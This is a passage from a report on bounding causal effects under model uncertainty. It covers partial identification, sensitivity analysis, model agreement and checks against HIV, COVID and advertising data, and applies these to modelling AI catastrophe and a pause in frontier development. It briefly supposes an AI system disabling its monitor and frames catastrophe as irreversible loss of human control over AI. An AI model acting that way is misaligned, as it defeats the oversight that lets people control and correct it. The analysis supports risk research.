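The bounds also apply only to the expected effect, which averages over the analyst's beliefs. With e at 10 percent, that average lies between −11 and +6.2 points, but the actual effect could be anywhere from −20 to +80. The choice of e is also a judgement, although the record of earlier ensembles can inform it.

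### Bounds that need no model

The economist Charles Manski developed a different approach, called partial identification. It starts with the full range of effects consistent with the data and narrows that range by adding assumptions one at a time.

In another invented example, half of a clinic's elderly patients attend balance classes. Over a year, 30 percent of those who attend have a fall, compared with 40 percent of those who don't. The clinic wants to know how the risk of a fall would differ if everyone attended rather than nobody.

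If everyone attended, the half who attend now would still have a risk of 30 percent, which contributes 15 points to the overall risk. It is unknown how many of the other half would fall if they took the classes. The number could be anywhere from none to all of them, which adds 0 to 50 points, so the overall risk would be between 15 and 65 percent. If nobody attended, the half who stay away now would contribute 20 points and the present attenders would add 0 to 50, so the overall risk would be between 20 and 70 percent. The effect is therefore between 15 − 70 = −55 and 65 − 20 = +45 points.

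When the outcome is a yes or a no, this range is always 100 percentage points wide. If a share p of the patients attend classes, the unseen outcomes they would have had without classes add 100p points to the width, and the unseen outcomes the others would have had with classes add 100(1 − p). The range also always includes zero, so without an assumption, data of this kind can never determine the sign of an effect. In their study of mothers and work, Rahman and colleagues found a range close to 100 points wide when they left out the instrument.

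The table shows what some assumptions do to the range.

| Assumption | Risk if everyone attends | Risk if nobody attends | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 to 65 percent | 20 to 70 percent | −55 to +45 |
| The classes never cause a fall | 15 to 35 percent | 35 to 70 percent | −55 to 0 |
| Without classes, attenders would fall at least as often as the others | 15 to 65 percent | 40 to 70 percent | −55 to +25 |
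| The same, both with and without classes | 15 to 30 percent | 40 to 70 percent | −55 to −10 |

If the classes never cause a fall, every attender who fell would also have fallen without them. The attenders' risk without classes is therefore at least 30 percent, and the overall risk if nobody attended is at least 15 + 20 = 35 percent. Likewise, non-attenders who didn't fall would not have fallen if they had attended, so their risk with classes is at most 40 percent. The overall risk if everyone attended is then at most 15 + 20 = 35 percent, so the effect can't be above zero.

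The third row fits a clinic whose doctors refer their frailest patients to the classes. Without classes, these patients would fall at least as often as the others, whose risk is 40 percent, so the lower bound on the overall risk without classes rises to 40 percent. But this assumption doesn't limit how the others would respond to the classes, and if the classes were bad for them, the effect could still be as high as +25. The last row adds the assumption that the frailer group would also be at least as likely to fall if everyone attended. The others would then have a risk of at most 30 percent in the classes, so the effect is at least as good as the simple difference of −10.

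None of these assumptions moves the lower end from −55, because the classes might have prevented a fall for every attender who didn't fall, and might also have prevented every fall among the people who didn't attend, had they done so. To rule that out, the clinic would have to assume a limit on the benefit, for example that no more than 80 percent of the attenders would have fallen without classes. That assumption alone would raise the lower end to −45.

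Narrowing the bounds this way requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less credible. Manski calls this the "law of decreasing credibility". Each assumption in the table could be false. For example, a patient might trip over a mat, or the pensioners who sign up might be the keen, healthy ones. But a critic can see exactly which assumption determines the sign of the effect and dispute it, which is harder to do when the range comes from a dozen complicated models.

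### Why an ensemble falls short of the full range

The identified set is the set of all effects compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Each model that fits the data and satisfies the assumptions gives one effect in that set. Adding such models to an ensemble can fill gaps between its estimates or widen their range, but the range cannot extend beyond the bounds of the identified set. It reaches the set's full width only if the ensemble includes the models at both extremes.

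In the exercise survey, the identified set ran from 0 to 1 when the hidden cause explained a quarter of the variance of exercise. If modellers picked effects from that range at random, n models would span (n − 1) / (n + 1) of it on average, which is a third for two models and 82 percent for ten. Real modellers instead prefer models that seem reasonable, and a model in which stress hides half the benefit of exercise may strike everyone as contrived, although it fits the survey perfectly.

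(Models that fit the data badly, or break one of the assumptions, can land outside the identified set. They may make the spread wider than the set, but this is no reason to trust it as a bound.)

Searching directly for the extremes avoids this problem. Rahman and colleagues train a flexible neural network to reproduce the data while making the effect as high as possible, then train it again to make the effect as low as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, the possible effects for a given causal graph form an unbroken interval, so the two extremes describe the whole set. In practice their search is approximate, and if it stops too early it will understate the range, as an ensemble does.

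When the analyst is unsure of the graph itself, the set of possible effects may consist of separate values instead of an interval. In 2009, the statistician Marloes Maathuis and colleagues proposed a method for finding these values. It uses the data to find which graphs remain possible, then estimates the treatment's effect under each one. The estimation is simple for linear models because the analyst only needs to know which variables directly cause the treatment. If the outcome is one of those causes, the effect is zero. Otherwise, a regression of the outcome on the treatment and its direct causes gives the effect.

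For the six graphs of Han and colleagues, the method gives {0, 1/3, 1/2} as the set of possible effects. Because the set includes 0, the data are consistent with the treatment having no effect. If the analyst also knows that the treatment always comes before the outcome, that rules out 0, and the effect is at least 1/3.

This list includes every graph that the data allow, unlike a collection of models that people happened to build. The guarantee holds only for the variables in the list. The basic method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the analyst has found the right group of graphs, but small samples often prevent the analyst from finding it.

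### Limits on hidden causes

An analyst can allow for hidden causes but limit how strong they may be. This is called sensitivity analysis. *Ensembled Prediction Intervals for Causal Outcomes Under Hidden Confounding* (Marmarelis, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2023) uses a popular version called the marginal sensitivity model. In this model, a person's odds of treatment given the recorded facts about them may differ by at most a factor of Γ (gamma) from their odds given everything relevant, including how they would fare.

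Half of the clinic's patients attend the classes, so if the clinic recorded nothing else about them, the estimated odds of attending are 1 to 1. With Γ = 2, the true odds for any kind of patient must lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. Attenders who fell make up 15 percent of all patients. If patients who would fall even with classes attend at odds of 1 to 2, twice as many of them stay away, or 30 percent of all patients, and the risk if everyone attended would be 45 percent. If they attend at odds of 2 to 1, the ones who stay away make up 7.5 percent of all patients, and the risk would be 22.5 percent. The same reasoning gives a risk of 30 to 55 percent if nobody attended. The effect therefore lies between 22.5 − 55 = −32.5 and 45 − 30 = +15 percentage points.

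| Largest allowed shift in the odds (Γ) | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden causes) | −10 |
| 1.33 | −20 to 0 |
| 2 | −32.5 to +15 |
| 5 | −46 to +34 |
| No limit | −55 to +45 |

The second row gives the breakdown point, the weakest hidden cause that could overturn the conclusion. Here, a factor that shifts the odds of attending by a third could account for the entire apparent benefit. Whether that is a large shift depends on the setting. If being over 80 shifts the odds by half, something as ordinary as age would be strong enough, provided it also strongly affected falls. The outside share of 2.4 percent in the disaster example is also a breakdown point. It is the smallest amount of doubt about the set of models that leaves the sign of the effect undetermined.

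The debate over smoking and lung cancer shows how useful a high breakdown point can be. In the 1950s, some statisticians suspected that a hidden trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with an argument that did not require a model of how smoke causes cancer. If smokers had nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers, a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could suggest a plausible trait that met this condition.

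In *Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale*, Jesson (2023) applied such limits to satellite data on how airborne particles affect clouds. The range for the effect reflected only limited data when he allowed no hidden causes, and it widened as he allowed hidden causes to be stronger. He also converts the limit into the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that hidden causes would have to account for, which an expert may find easier to judge than an odds ratio.

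In one of Jesson's simulations, the bounds followed the true effect where he had data but became meaningless elsewhere, even though he knew the true strength of the hidden cause. This is worrying for anyone forecasting an untried measure, because a limit on hidden causes helps to correct a comparison between treated and untreated people but can't replace observations of conditions that have never occurred.

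Marmarelis and colleagues apply the same limit to an ensemble. They train many models on the same data, then shift weight among them, within the limits set by Γ, to find the highest and lowest outcomes the mixture allows for a given person. When half the people receive a treatment, Γ = 2 lets each model's weight range from 0.75 to 1.5 times its original value. In their three tests, this gave narrower intervals than rival methods did at the same coverage (the share of true outcomes that fall inside the interval). But the intervals are for individual outcomes, not average effects, and the method assumes that some allowed set of weights recovers the truth. Reweighting also cannot move any quantile of the mixture beyond that of the most extreme model, so an error shared by all the models carries over to the interval.

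### A lower bound on the uncertainty

Climate scientists face this problem with models that took decades to build. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, examined forecasts of winter rain and snow around the Mediterranean. They ran 408 versions of one climate model, each with different settings, at the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level and at twice that level. The effect of the doubling, calculated separately for each version, ranged from a 28 percent decrease in rain and snow to a 20 percent increase.

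They call this range "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". The wording is awkward but exact, because researchers had tried only some of the possible settings and starting conditions, and further experiments could widen the range. All 408 versions also shared one basic structure, so this report treats them as variants of a single model. Models with other structures could widen the range further. This limited search already left open whether rainfall would rise or fall, and a fuller one is unlikely to settle it. The uncertainty is at least as large as this range, and the true change may lie outside it.

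Known flaws in the models of the time supported this reading. They left out the carbon cycle and much of the chemistry of the air and oceans, and they simulated hurricanes and El Niño poorly. For many of these flaws, the researchers thought nobody could even guess in which direction the forecast was wrong. They compared this to a driver who has spent a lifetime in Spain and then visits South Africa, where people drive on the left. The driver might expect different speed limits but still assume that everyone keeps to the right.

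Stainforth and colleagues also warn against inferring probabilities from how the results are distributed between the two ends of the range. A modeller can describe ice in clouds by how fast it falls or by how long it takes to fall a given distance, and the simulation is the same either way. In an invented example where the speed can be anything from 0.5 to 2 metres per second, testing evenly spaced speeds puts a fifth of the runs below 0.8, while testing evenly spaced times puts half of them there. This arbitrary choice changes how the forecasts are distributed but leaves the slowest and fastest cases the same.

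They allow an analyst to drop a model if its result depends on a process it cannot represent, or if it simulates today's climate much worse than other models of its generation. Dropping such models can justifiably narrow the range. Ranking the rest by their fit to observations is pointless, in their view, when every model misses by a wide margin. A model that misses the observations by five standard errors is not meaningfully more credible than one that misses by seven.

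The companion term in this literature is "non-discountable envelope", meaning a range of outcomes that planners can't safely ignore. Stainforth (2024) still used both phrases in lecture slides 17 years later. If a model inside the envelope predicts that a measure will do harm, decision-makers have a reason to take that possibility seriously, but harm remains possible even if no model predicts it.

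### Is agreement evidence?

Many scientists become more confident in a result when all the models give similar answers. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) found 118 articles in leading climate journals that relied on such agreement, but warned that how much it means depends on how independent the models are, which the field had hardly examined. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the added confidence is justified. The answer matters for bounds because an analyst who wants to keep the outside share small will usually cite agreement among the models.

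The argument began in ecology with Levins (1966). In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, he pointed out that every workable model contains false simplifications, so a result may come from the simplifications and not from nature. He proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He summarized the approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called a result a "robust theorem" if all the models led to something similar.

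His main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One of his models had two distinct habitats and another had a continuous range of them. Neither included genetics, so a third modeled a single gene with two variants. All three models supported the claim.

Levins also gave an example of a result that fails the test because it depends on leaving predators out. In a standard equation for population growth, a species that breeds faster ends up with a smaller average population, but adding a term for predators can reverse this. If the environment can support 1,000 animals and predators remove a tenth of the population per unit of time, the population settles at 1,000 × (1 − 0.1 / r), where r is the breeding rate. This gives 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

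Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that comparing models with one another involves no data, so it cannot confirm anything about the world. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, recounts a related point by the philosopher James Woodward, that if the set of models is complete and one of them is true, then whatever they all imply must be true. Scientists are almost never in that position. The simple bound also needed a complete set, with no belief left for models outside it.

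Levins replied in the same year that formal critiques of this kind treat a process of investigation as a fixed thing. According to Lloyd, he also insisted that the method does draw on data, because scientists have evidence for the shared assumption and for many of the varied ones. The more widely the other assumptions vary, the more reason there is to think that the result depends on the shared assumption. If scientists have good evidence that the shared assumption is true, they have good reason to believe the result. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, took a similar view and described the method as a tool for something close to confirmation.

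Lloyd builds on this reply with the case of global warming. In 58 simulations of the twentieth century, 14 climate models that included greenhouse gases reproduced a warming of about 0.8 degrees, although they represented clouds and other processes differently. Laboratory experiments going back to John Tyndall in the nineteenth century support greenhouse gases as the common cause, and observations support many of the parts that differ between models. In her view, success across such varied models confirms the common cause as well as each model separately.

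Lloyd's comparison case shows that agreement among models is weak evidence on its own. Five models with only natural causes, such as volcanoes, also agreed with one another in 19 simulations, but their temperatures were lower than those measured, while the other group's matched. Lloyd also limits her claim to explaining the past. She notes that exposure to the virus explains every case of measles but is a poor predictor of who will catch it. Evidence that a cause is real may therefore not settle how large its future effect will be.

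In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered whether agreement among models justifies concluding that a forecast is probably true, becoming much more confident in it, or regarding the evidence for it as more secure. Each is reasonable under certain conditions, but she did not find that the climate models of the time met them. Models that leave out the same processes, or simplify them in the same way, can agree because they share an error.

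Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks this problem comes from the question being asked rather than from the models. Following Parker, he counts models as agreeing on a claim when each model's output implies it. Such agreement favours the claim over its denial if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and he argues that even closely related models can meet that condition.

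Suppose, for illustration, that three models all estimate an effect between −10 and −2 points. Each model has an 80 percent chance of giving an estimate in that range if the true effect lies there, and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. If the models are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds that the true effect is in the range by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If they are exact copies, their agreement still doubles the odds, because copies provide as much evidence as one model. Agreement would provide no evidence only if a shared error made the models equally likely to agree whether or not the true effect was in the range.

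The analyst can't use the models' agreement to decide where the range should end, because models with effects between −10 and −2 also agree that the effect lies between −15 and 0, and between −11 and +20. Dethier believes that most of the interesting questions in current climate science involve choosing between overlapping ranges like these, which would explain Parker's disappointing findings. He adds that other ways of using the same models might still be informative.

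If Dethier is right, agreement among models can provide some support for the claim that a measure helps, because helping and not helping exclude each other, but it can't show how large the effect might be. Even that support assumes that each model is more likely to predict a benefit when there is one than when there isn't. Dethier presumes this of climate models because researchers have tested them thoroughly against present-day observations. Nobody has tested models of AI catastrophe in that way, and a modeller who expected a measure to work may have built that expectation into the model.

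Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account of robustness is more practical for modellers. He asks what else could explain the agreement between results and whether a new test rules that explanation out. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jittering in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Trying more kinds of pollen would have done little to test this. Brown ruled it out by finding the same motion in particles of rock and other matter that had never lived.

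This test shows that the differences between the HIV models matter more than their number. All twelve might have predicted a substantial benefit because they all assumed that treatment would not lead to more sexual risk-taking. Adding a thirteenth model in which people did take more risks would test this explanation, whereas adding one with a finer breakdown by age would not. If the model with more risk-taking also predicted a substantial benefit, the analyst would have a reason to set aside less belief for models outside the set.

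## Checking a set of models against what happened

Researchers can use a thirteenth HIV model to test whether a predicted benefit still appears when an assumption changes, but they need data from outside the models to find out whether the benefit is real. Such data are always incomplete for effects.

### Only one of the outcomes happens

An effect is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever occurs. A researcher can observe what a woman earns the year after she takes a training course, but not what she would have earned that year without it. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, point out that this is the core of what Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986.

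Forecasts of a single outcome are much easier to check, but a correct one may be little evidence about the effect. Suppose a town lowers its speed limit, and 80 people are injured on its roads in the following year. One model had predicted 100 injuries without the new limit and 80 with it, while another had predicted 80 either way. Both forecasts were exactly right, even though the models differ on whether the limit prevented any injuries.

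A model can also predict the effect correctly while getting the outcome wrong. If cheap petrol brings more traffic, the town might have 110 injuries with the new limit when it would have had 130 without it. The first model's forecast with the limit would then be 30 too low, but its predicted effect of 20 fewer injuries would be right, because its forecast without the limit is also 30 too low and the two errors cancel.

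Researchers can partly check a forecast of an intervention's effect, even though they observe only one of the two outcomes that define it. They can score the forecast of the observed outcome. They can also treat one model as true, which gives them both outcomes, and check whether the range of effects forecast by the other models includes its effect. They can compare estimates with a randomised trial, whose control group stands in for the missing outcome. Or they can test predictions about the steps between the intervention and the outcome, such as how many drivers slow down.

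### Ten HIV models and a household survey

*Assessment of epidemic projections using recent HIV survey data in South Africa* (Eaton, Bacaër and colleagues, 2015) compared ten models' projections of the course of South Africa's HIV epidemic with a national survey that tested about 20,000 people in 2012 and reported its results in 2014. The projections were produced between 2010 and 2012, though one team later updated the number of people on treatment and changed nothing else. The earlier comparison by Eaton and colleagues, in which twelve models broadly agreed about the effect of treatment, had raised confidence in such projections.

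| Quantity in 2012 | Survey estimate (95 percent interval) | The ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 15 to 49 with HIV | 18.8 percent (17.5 to 20.3) | All lower, eight of them below the interval |
| Change in that share since 2008 | +1.9 points (−0.1 to +3.9) | Eight flat or falling |
| New infections per 100 person-years | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.1) | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Adults on treatment | 1.83 million (1.54 to 2.12) | Six inside the interval |
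| Women on treatment for each man | 2.22 (1.73 to 2.71) | All lower |

The models were more accurate in projecting which groups would have HIV. Those that included age were right that HIV would become less common among people under 25 and more common among people over 50. A commentary in the same journal, *Can we know in advance whether models will get it right?* (2015), concluded that the models got many of the details right but the big picture wrong.

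All ten models were too low, but that alone is not conclusive evidence of shared errors. If reality were like an eleventh model from the same population, it would come out above the other ten one time in eleven. But there are other signs of shared errors. Four of the models took their overall trend from estimates by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, and those estimates probably misrepresented the recent trend. Models fitted directly to age-specific data from earlier household surveys tended to do better.

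The models' underestimate of the share of adults with HIV is harder to interpret as evidence about the effect of treatment. That share can rise because more people become infected or because fewer infected people die, and treatment is supposed to reduce both infections and deaths. The survey's separate estimate of new infections was also higher than the models had projected, which suggests that fewer deaths were not the only reason for the underestimate.

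Eaton and colleagues offer two explanations. The first people to start treatment may have been the sickest, who were unlikely to be passing the virus on. Treatment would then have prevented fewer infections than the models assumed, but extending it to healthier people might prevent more than the models forecast. Alternatively, treatment may have been less effective in everyday life than in trials because patients missed doses or dropped out. In that case, extending it would prevent fewer infections than forecast. The survey showed that the models had the epidemic's path wrong, but not whether they had overestimated or underestimated the benefit of expanding treatment.

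The survey also found that more people had several partners and that condom use was less consistent, whereas the models had held sexual behaviour constant. The reported change can explain only part of the models' errors, because it was largest among people under 25 and the errors were larger for older adults.

### When the assumptions fail first

A projection of what will happen "if 80 percent of people get vaccinated" can be wrong because the model is bad or because only 70 percent get vaccinated. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) had to separate these two kinds of error.

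The hub brought together academic teams that projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. It ran 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, with four to nine teams in each, and released 14 of them. Of the remaining two, one was for practice and one was never released because the Omicron variant had made it obsolete. Each round had four scenarios, usually formed by combining high and low values for each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads.

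Howerton and colleagues dealt with failed assumptions by scoring only what they called "plausible scenario-weeks". They discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant reached half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For each remaining week, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. This left 31 percent of all combinations of scenario and week. On average, a scenario lasted 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant invalidated it.

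In the remaining weeks, the hub's combined 95 percent intervals contained the true number of cases 79 percent of the time, hospital admissions 80 percent of the time, and deaths 78 percent of the time. Coverage for a typical single model was only 40 to 42 percent. Howerton and colleagues describe the combined result as "near target levels", which is generous, since the intervals missed about one time in five instead of one time in 20.

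The hub treated each model as a different hypothesis about the world and kept every model's range as a possibility, trimming only the most extreme values. Combining the models this way also improved the scores, compared with averaging the ends of the ranges. Suppose one model predicts 100 to 200 deaths and another predicts 300 to 400. Averaging gives 200 to 300, which neither model predicts.

Some of the successes were accidental. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the most accurate projections, but this happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. The scenarios for the Delta variant gave a realistic range for how easily it spread, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave.

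The evaluators acknowledge that choosing the best scenario after the event also gives the hub an advantage over an ordinary forecaster, who gets only one attempt. They suggest rerunning old projections with the assumptions that turned out to be true, which would be a cleaner test of the models.

The evaluation also scored each path separately, which matters more for intervention effects. Howerton and colleagues note that a decision about a measure depends on the difference between scenarios with and without it, and say they did not assess such differences. The hub's projections informed the September 2022 decision to recommend new boosters widely, but a coverage of 80 percent does not measure how accurately the models predicted the boosters' effect.

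According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the hub's June 2023 round had six scenarios and extended two years ahead, almost five times the average length of the earlier scenarios.

### Treating one model as the truth

Modellers can run a simulated epidemic twice, with and without a measure, so they know the measure's true effect inside the simulation. In a "perfect model" test, they treat one model as reality and check whether the range of the other models' forecasts includes its effect. They repeat the test with each model in turn.

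The five HIV models that forecast the benefit of starting 3 million South Africans on treatment gave estimates from 64,000 to 327,000 infections avoided. If the lowest estimate is the truth, it falls outside the range of the other four, which is 111,000 to 327,000. The highest estimate also falls outside the range of the other four, but each of the three in the middle falls inside, so coverage is three out of five. This result is guaranteed because the lowest and highest estimates always lie outside the range of the rest.

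The test is more informative for other kinds of interval. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the remaining models' mean would cover four of the five. With the lowest model left out, for example, the interval runs from 57,000 to 368,000 and just includes that model's value.

In a stricter version, the modellers use the chosen model to generate artificial records without the measure, calibrate the other models to those records, and then forecast the measure's effect with those calibrated models. The two rival models of the exercise survey would fail this test, since each fits the other's records perfectly but gets the effect wrong.

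Failing this kind of test shows that an ensemble is too narrow, but passing it doesn't show that the ensemble is wide enough. For example, the HIV models all assumed that sexual behaviour would stay the same, so the test couldn't have shown how well the ensemble would forecast if behaviour changed.

### Comparing estimates with randomised trials

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used a randomised trial to test the methods economists relied on when they had no trial. The National Supported Work programme had offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects and randomly assigned about half of those in its evaluation to a control group. Among the men LaLonde studied, training raised 1978 earnings by $886. He then replaced the control group with men from national surveys and checked whether standard methods gave the same result.

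Most of the methods gave very different answers from the trial, and many suggested that training had greatly reduced earnings. The men in the surveys were a poor comparison group because they had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, while the men in the trial had earned $3,000. LaLonde also found that checking how well each method fitted the data was little help in identifying the ones that came close to the trial's result.

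Dehejia and Wahba were more optimistic in 1999. They compared 185 of the trained men, whose 1974 earnings were also on record, only with similar men from the surveys. Their estimates came close to the trial's result for this group, $1,794. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) obtained $1,571 and $1,713 from the same data with two other methods. But it also gives the trial's 95 percent interval as $479 to $3,110, so when an estimate falls within $100 of the trial's central estimate, that closeness is partly luck.

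Imbens and Xu applied ten methods to these data. When they kept only men who had close counterparts in the other group, the methods agreed more closely. With one survey, the estimates centred on the trial's result for the remaining men, $1,911. With the other, every estimate was negative although the trial showed a gain of $306, but the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference. In LaLonde's original sample, most methods again gave similar estimates, most of them negative.

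An analyst without the trial data would have seen the methods agree in each case, with no sign of which agreement to trust. A placebo test, which uses the same methods to estimate an effect already known to be zero, could have warned the analyst. The training took place after 1975, so it cannot have changed earnings in 1975. The trial data correctly gave an effect close to zero, but every method that used survey data found a large loss. This was true even for the survey that had led to the right answer for 1978, so Imbens and Xu think that success could have created false confidence.

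Researchers still test new methods on these data. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025), for example, uses them to test a method that combines trial and survey evidence in adjustable proportions. These researchers now know which number to aim for, so a close match is weaker evidence that a method works than it was in 1999.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 randomised trials of advertising campaigns on Facebook. They then imitated an analyst with no control group by comparing users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who did not. Both of their methods used more than 5,000 facts about each user to adjust for differences between the two groups. The table shows the median percentage increase in each kind of response.

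| Response | Randomised trials | Machine-learning method | Matching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29 | 83 | 173 |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18 | 58 | 176 |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5 | 24 | 64 |

For final steps such as purchases, even the better method gave nearly five times the trials' figure. An analyst who treated the two methods as an ensemble would have put the typical effect between 24 and 64 percent, while the trials put it at 5 percent. Having about 7.9 billion observations did not prevent the error. Facebook selects who sees each advertisement through rapid auctions, and it does not usually keep all the details. Without those details, neither method could fully remove the effect of that selection. Gordon and colleagues therefore see the failure as more of a data problem than a model problem.

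With so many trials, researchers can at least measure how wrong a method usually is and use that to judge how much to trust its next estimate, but people who forecast catastrophes have no such record of past errors.

### What can be checked for AI

Modellers have no past AI catastrophes to check their models against, and Jackson and colleagues add that even near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for catastrophes to validate the models would defeat the purpose of building them.

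Even for ordinary cyberattacks, the outcome without AI is getting harder to observe. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was used in an attack. As hackers come to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without it for comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers may eventually have to recruit participants for trials to measure how much AI adds.

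Their workshop proposed several partial substitutes for checking outcomes. One is sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. If the result barely changes when an input varies across its plausible range, the modeller doesn't need to know that input precisely. If it changes a lot, the modeller should not report a single figure. But the analysis covers only what is in the model, so a model that holds competitors' behaviour fixed will show no sensitivity to how they respond to a pause.

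Another proposal is to check whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. The workshop suggested measuring importance with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which an analyst could add the inputs. Suppose monitoring alone lowers a risk from 10 percent to 6 percent, access controls alone lower it to 7 percent, and the two together lower it to 5 percent. Monitoring lowers the risk by 4 percentage points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3 points. Access controls lower it by 3 points if added first and 1 if added second, so their Shapley value is 2 points.

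Even when experts disagree on the numbers, monitoring may rank first for all of them. But they are all filling in the same model, and if it leaves out the possibility that an AI system could disable the monitor, monitoring may still be the worse choice. Jackson and colleagues accept that stable rankings show only that a model is internally coherent.

Testing single steps of a model, as in the trials of novice hackers, provides evidence from outside it. Modellers should compare the result with their own estimate before adding it to the model, because a model can't fail a test on data that it has already absorbed. (EleutherAI's test of a prediction about a safeguard comes in a later section.)

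How much such tests help depends on the steps they leave out. Suppose an effect is the product of five probabilities and trials have measured three of them exactly. If each of the other two could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, their product could range from 0.01 to 0.81, so the predicted effect could still vary 81-fold.

The workshop also recommended listing each model's assumptions with the evidence for them, and revising the model when an assumption fails rather than on a fixed date. The hub's experience supports this, since a new variant could make a projection obsolete within weeks of its release. A much more capable AI system could do the same to a risk model. Tracking assumptions shows when to stop trusting a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong even if its assumptions hold.

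Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, can soon be checked against outcomes. The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario against later events, and such grading can expose a bad baseline. A bad baseline can also distort estimates of an intervention's effect, because the absolute reduction from an intervention depends on the baseline. However, a high grade can overstate the evidence for a forecast, because many predictions about AI progress tend to come true or fail together. For example, if one new system raises ten benchmark scores, correctly predicting all ten rises is little more evidence than correctly predicting one.

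Even a perfect record of predicting trends would not validate a model's prediction of an intervention's effect. Suppose two models correctly predict that AI time horizons will double every four months as long as no one halts large training runs. In one model, all progress comes from making those runs larger, while in the other it comes from new ideas that researchers can test in small experiments. A one-year halt to large runs would prevent three doublings in the first model, leaving the time horizon at an eighth of what it would have been without the halt. In the second model, the halt would change nothing.

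A real pause could distinguish the two models if it lasted long enough. They give different predictions for events like Anthropic's delay to the pretraining of its next model, during which smaller experiments continue. But that delay is only six weeks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by roughly 27 percent in that time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was far wider than that, so such a small difference would be very hard to detect.

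## Estimating the effect of slowing frontier AI development

A pause could delay dangerous AI systems without making them safer when they arrive. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on what happens in the extra time, and some models predict that it would lower the risk while others predict that it would not.

The extra time could help if developers spend it on safety research, as Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). However, people would keep using existing systems during a pause, and each month of use adds to the chance that one of them causes a disaster. Even if the research makes the next systems safer, the pause would delay their release and so prolong the use of the riskier ones.

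Rivals may use a slowdown to catch up. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. Finally, factories keep making chips during a pause, so developers would restart with more computing power and could make up some of the lost time.

### The hazard equation

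The economist Li Gan puts safety research and exposure into one equation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate λ is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

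λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, which is the danger per month of having systems of capability F in the world. This danger accumulates over time even if no one develops anything new.

The second term is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is the number of units gained per month. Halving the pace of development halves the monthly step hazard but doubles the time needed to make the same gain, so the total stays the same. Gan compares the two hazards to those a mountaineer faces: cold and thin air on every day spent high up, and the chance of a fall on every stretch climbed, however slowly.

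The last factor contains S, the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards, and they stay halved for all later systems unless the knowledge goes out of date.

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If H is 1.386, the probability is 75 percent. Suppose half of this H comes from state hazard and half from step hazard, and nobody does any safety research. If developers take twice as long at every level of capability, the state half doubles from 0.693 to 1.386 and the step half stays at 0.693. H rises to 2.08, and the probability rises to 87.5 percent.

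### Three models of one pause

Three simple models illustrate how much the estimated effect of a pause depends on model structure. In each, a 12-month pause comes before an 18-month takeoff, which then proceeds as it would have without the pause. All three give a 75 percent risk if development continues at full speed. The models leave out rivals and accumulating chips.

In model A, all the danger comes from steps, and a year of safety research multiplies every later hazard by 0.36, which lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to about 0.49. In model B, the danger also comes from steps, but research achieves nothing, so developers take the same steps a year later at the same risk. In model C, research also achieves nothing, and all the danger comes from a constant state hazard of 1.386 / 18 = 0.077 a month. The pause lengthens exposure from 18 months to 30, which raises the cumulative hazard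 to 2.31.

| Model | Source of danger | Safety research | Risk without pause | Risk with pause | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steps | Multiplies later hazard by 0.36 | 75 percent | 39 percent | −36 |
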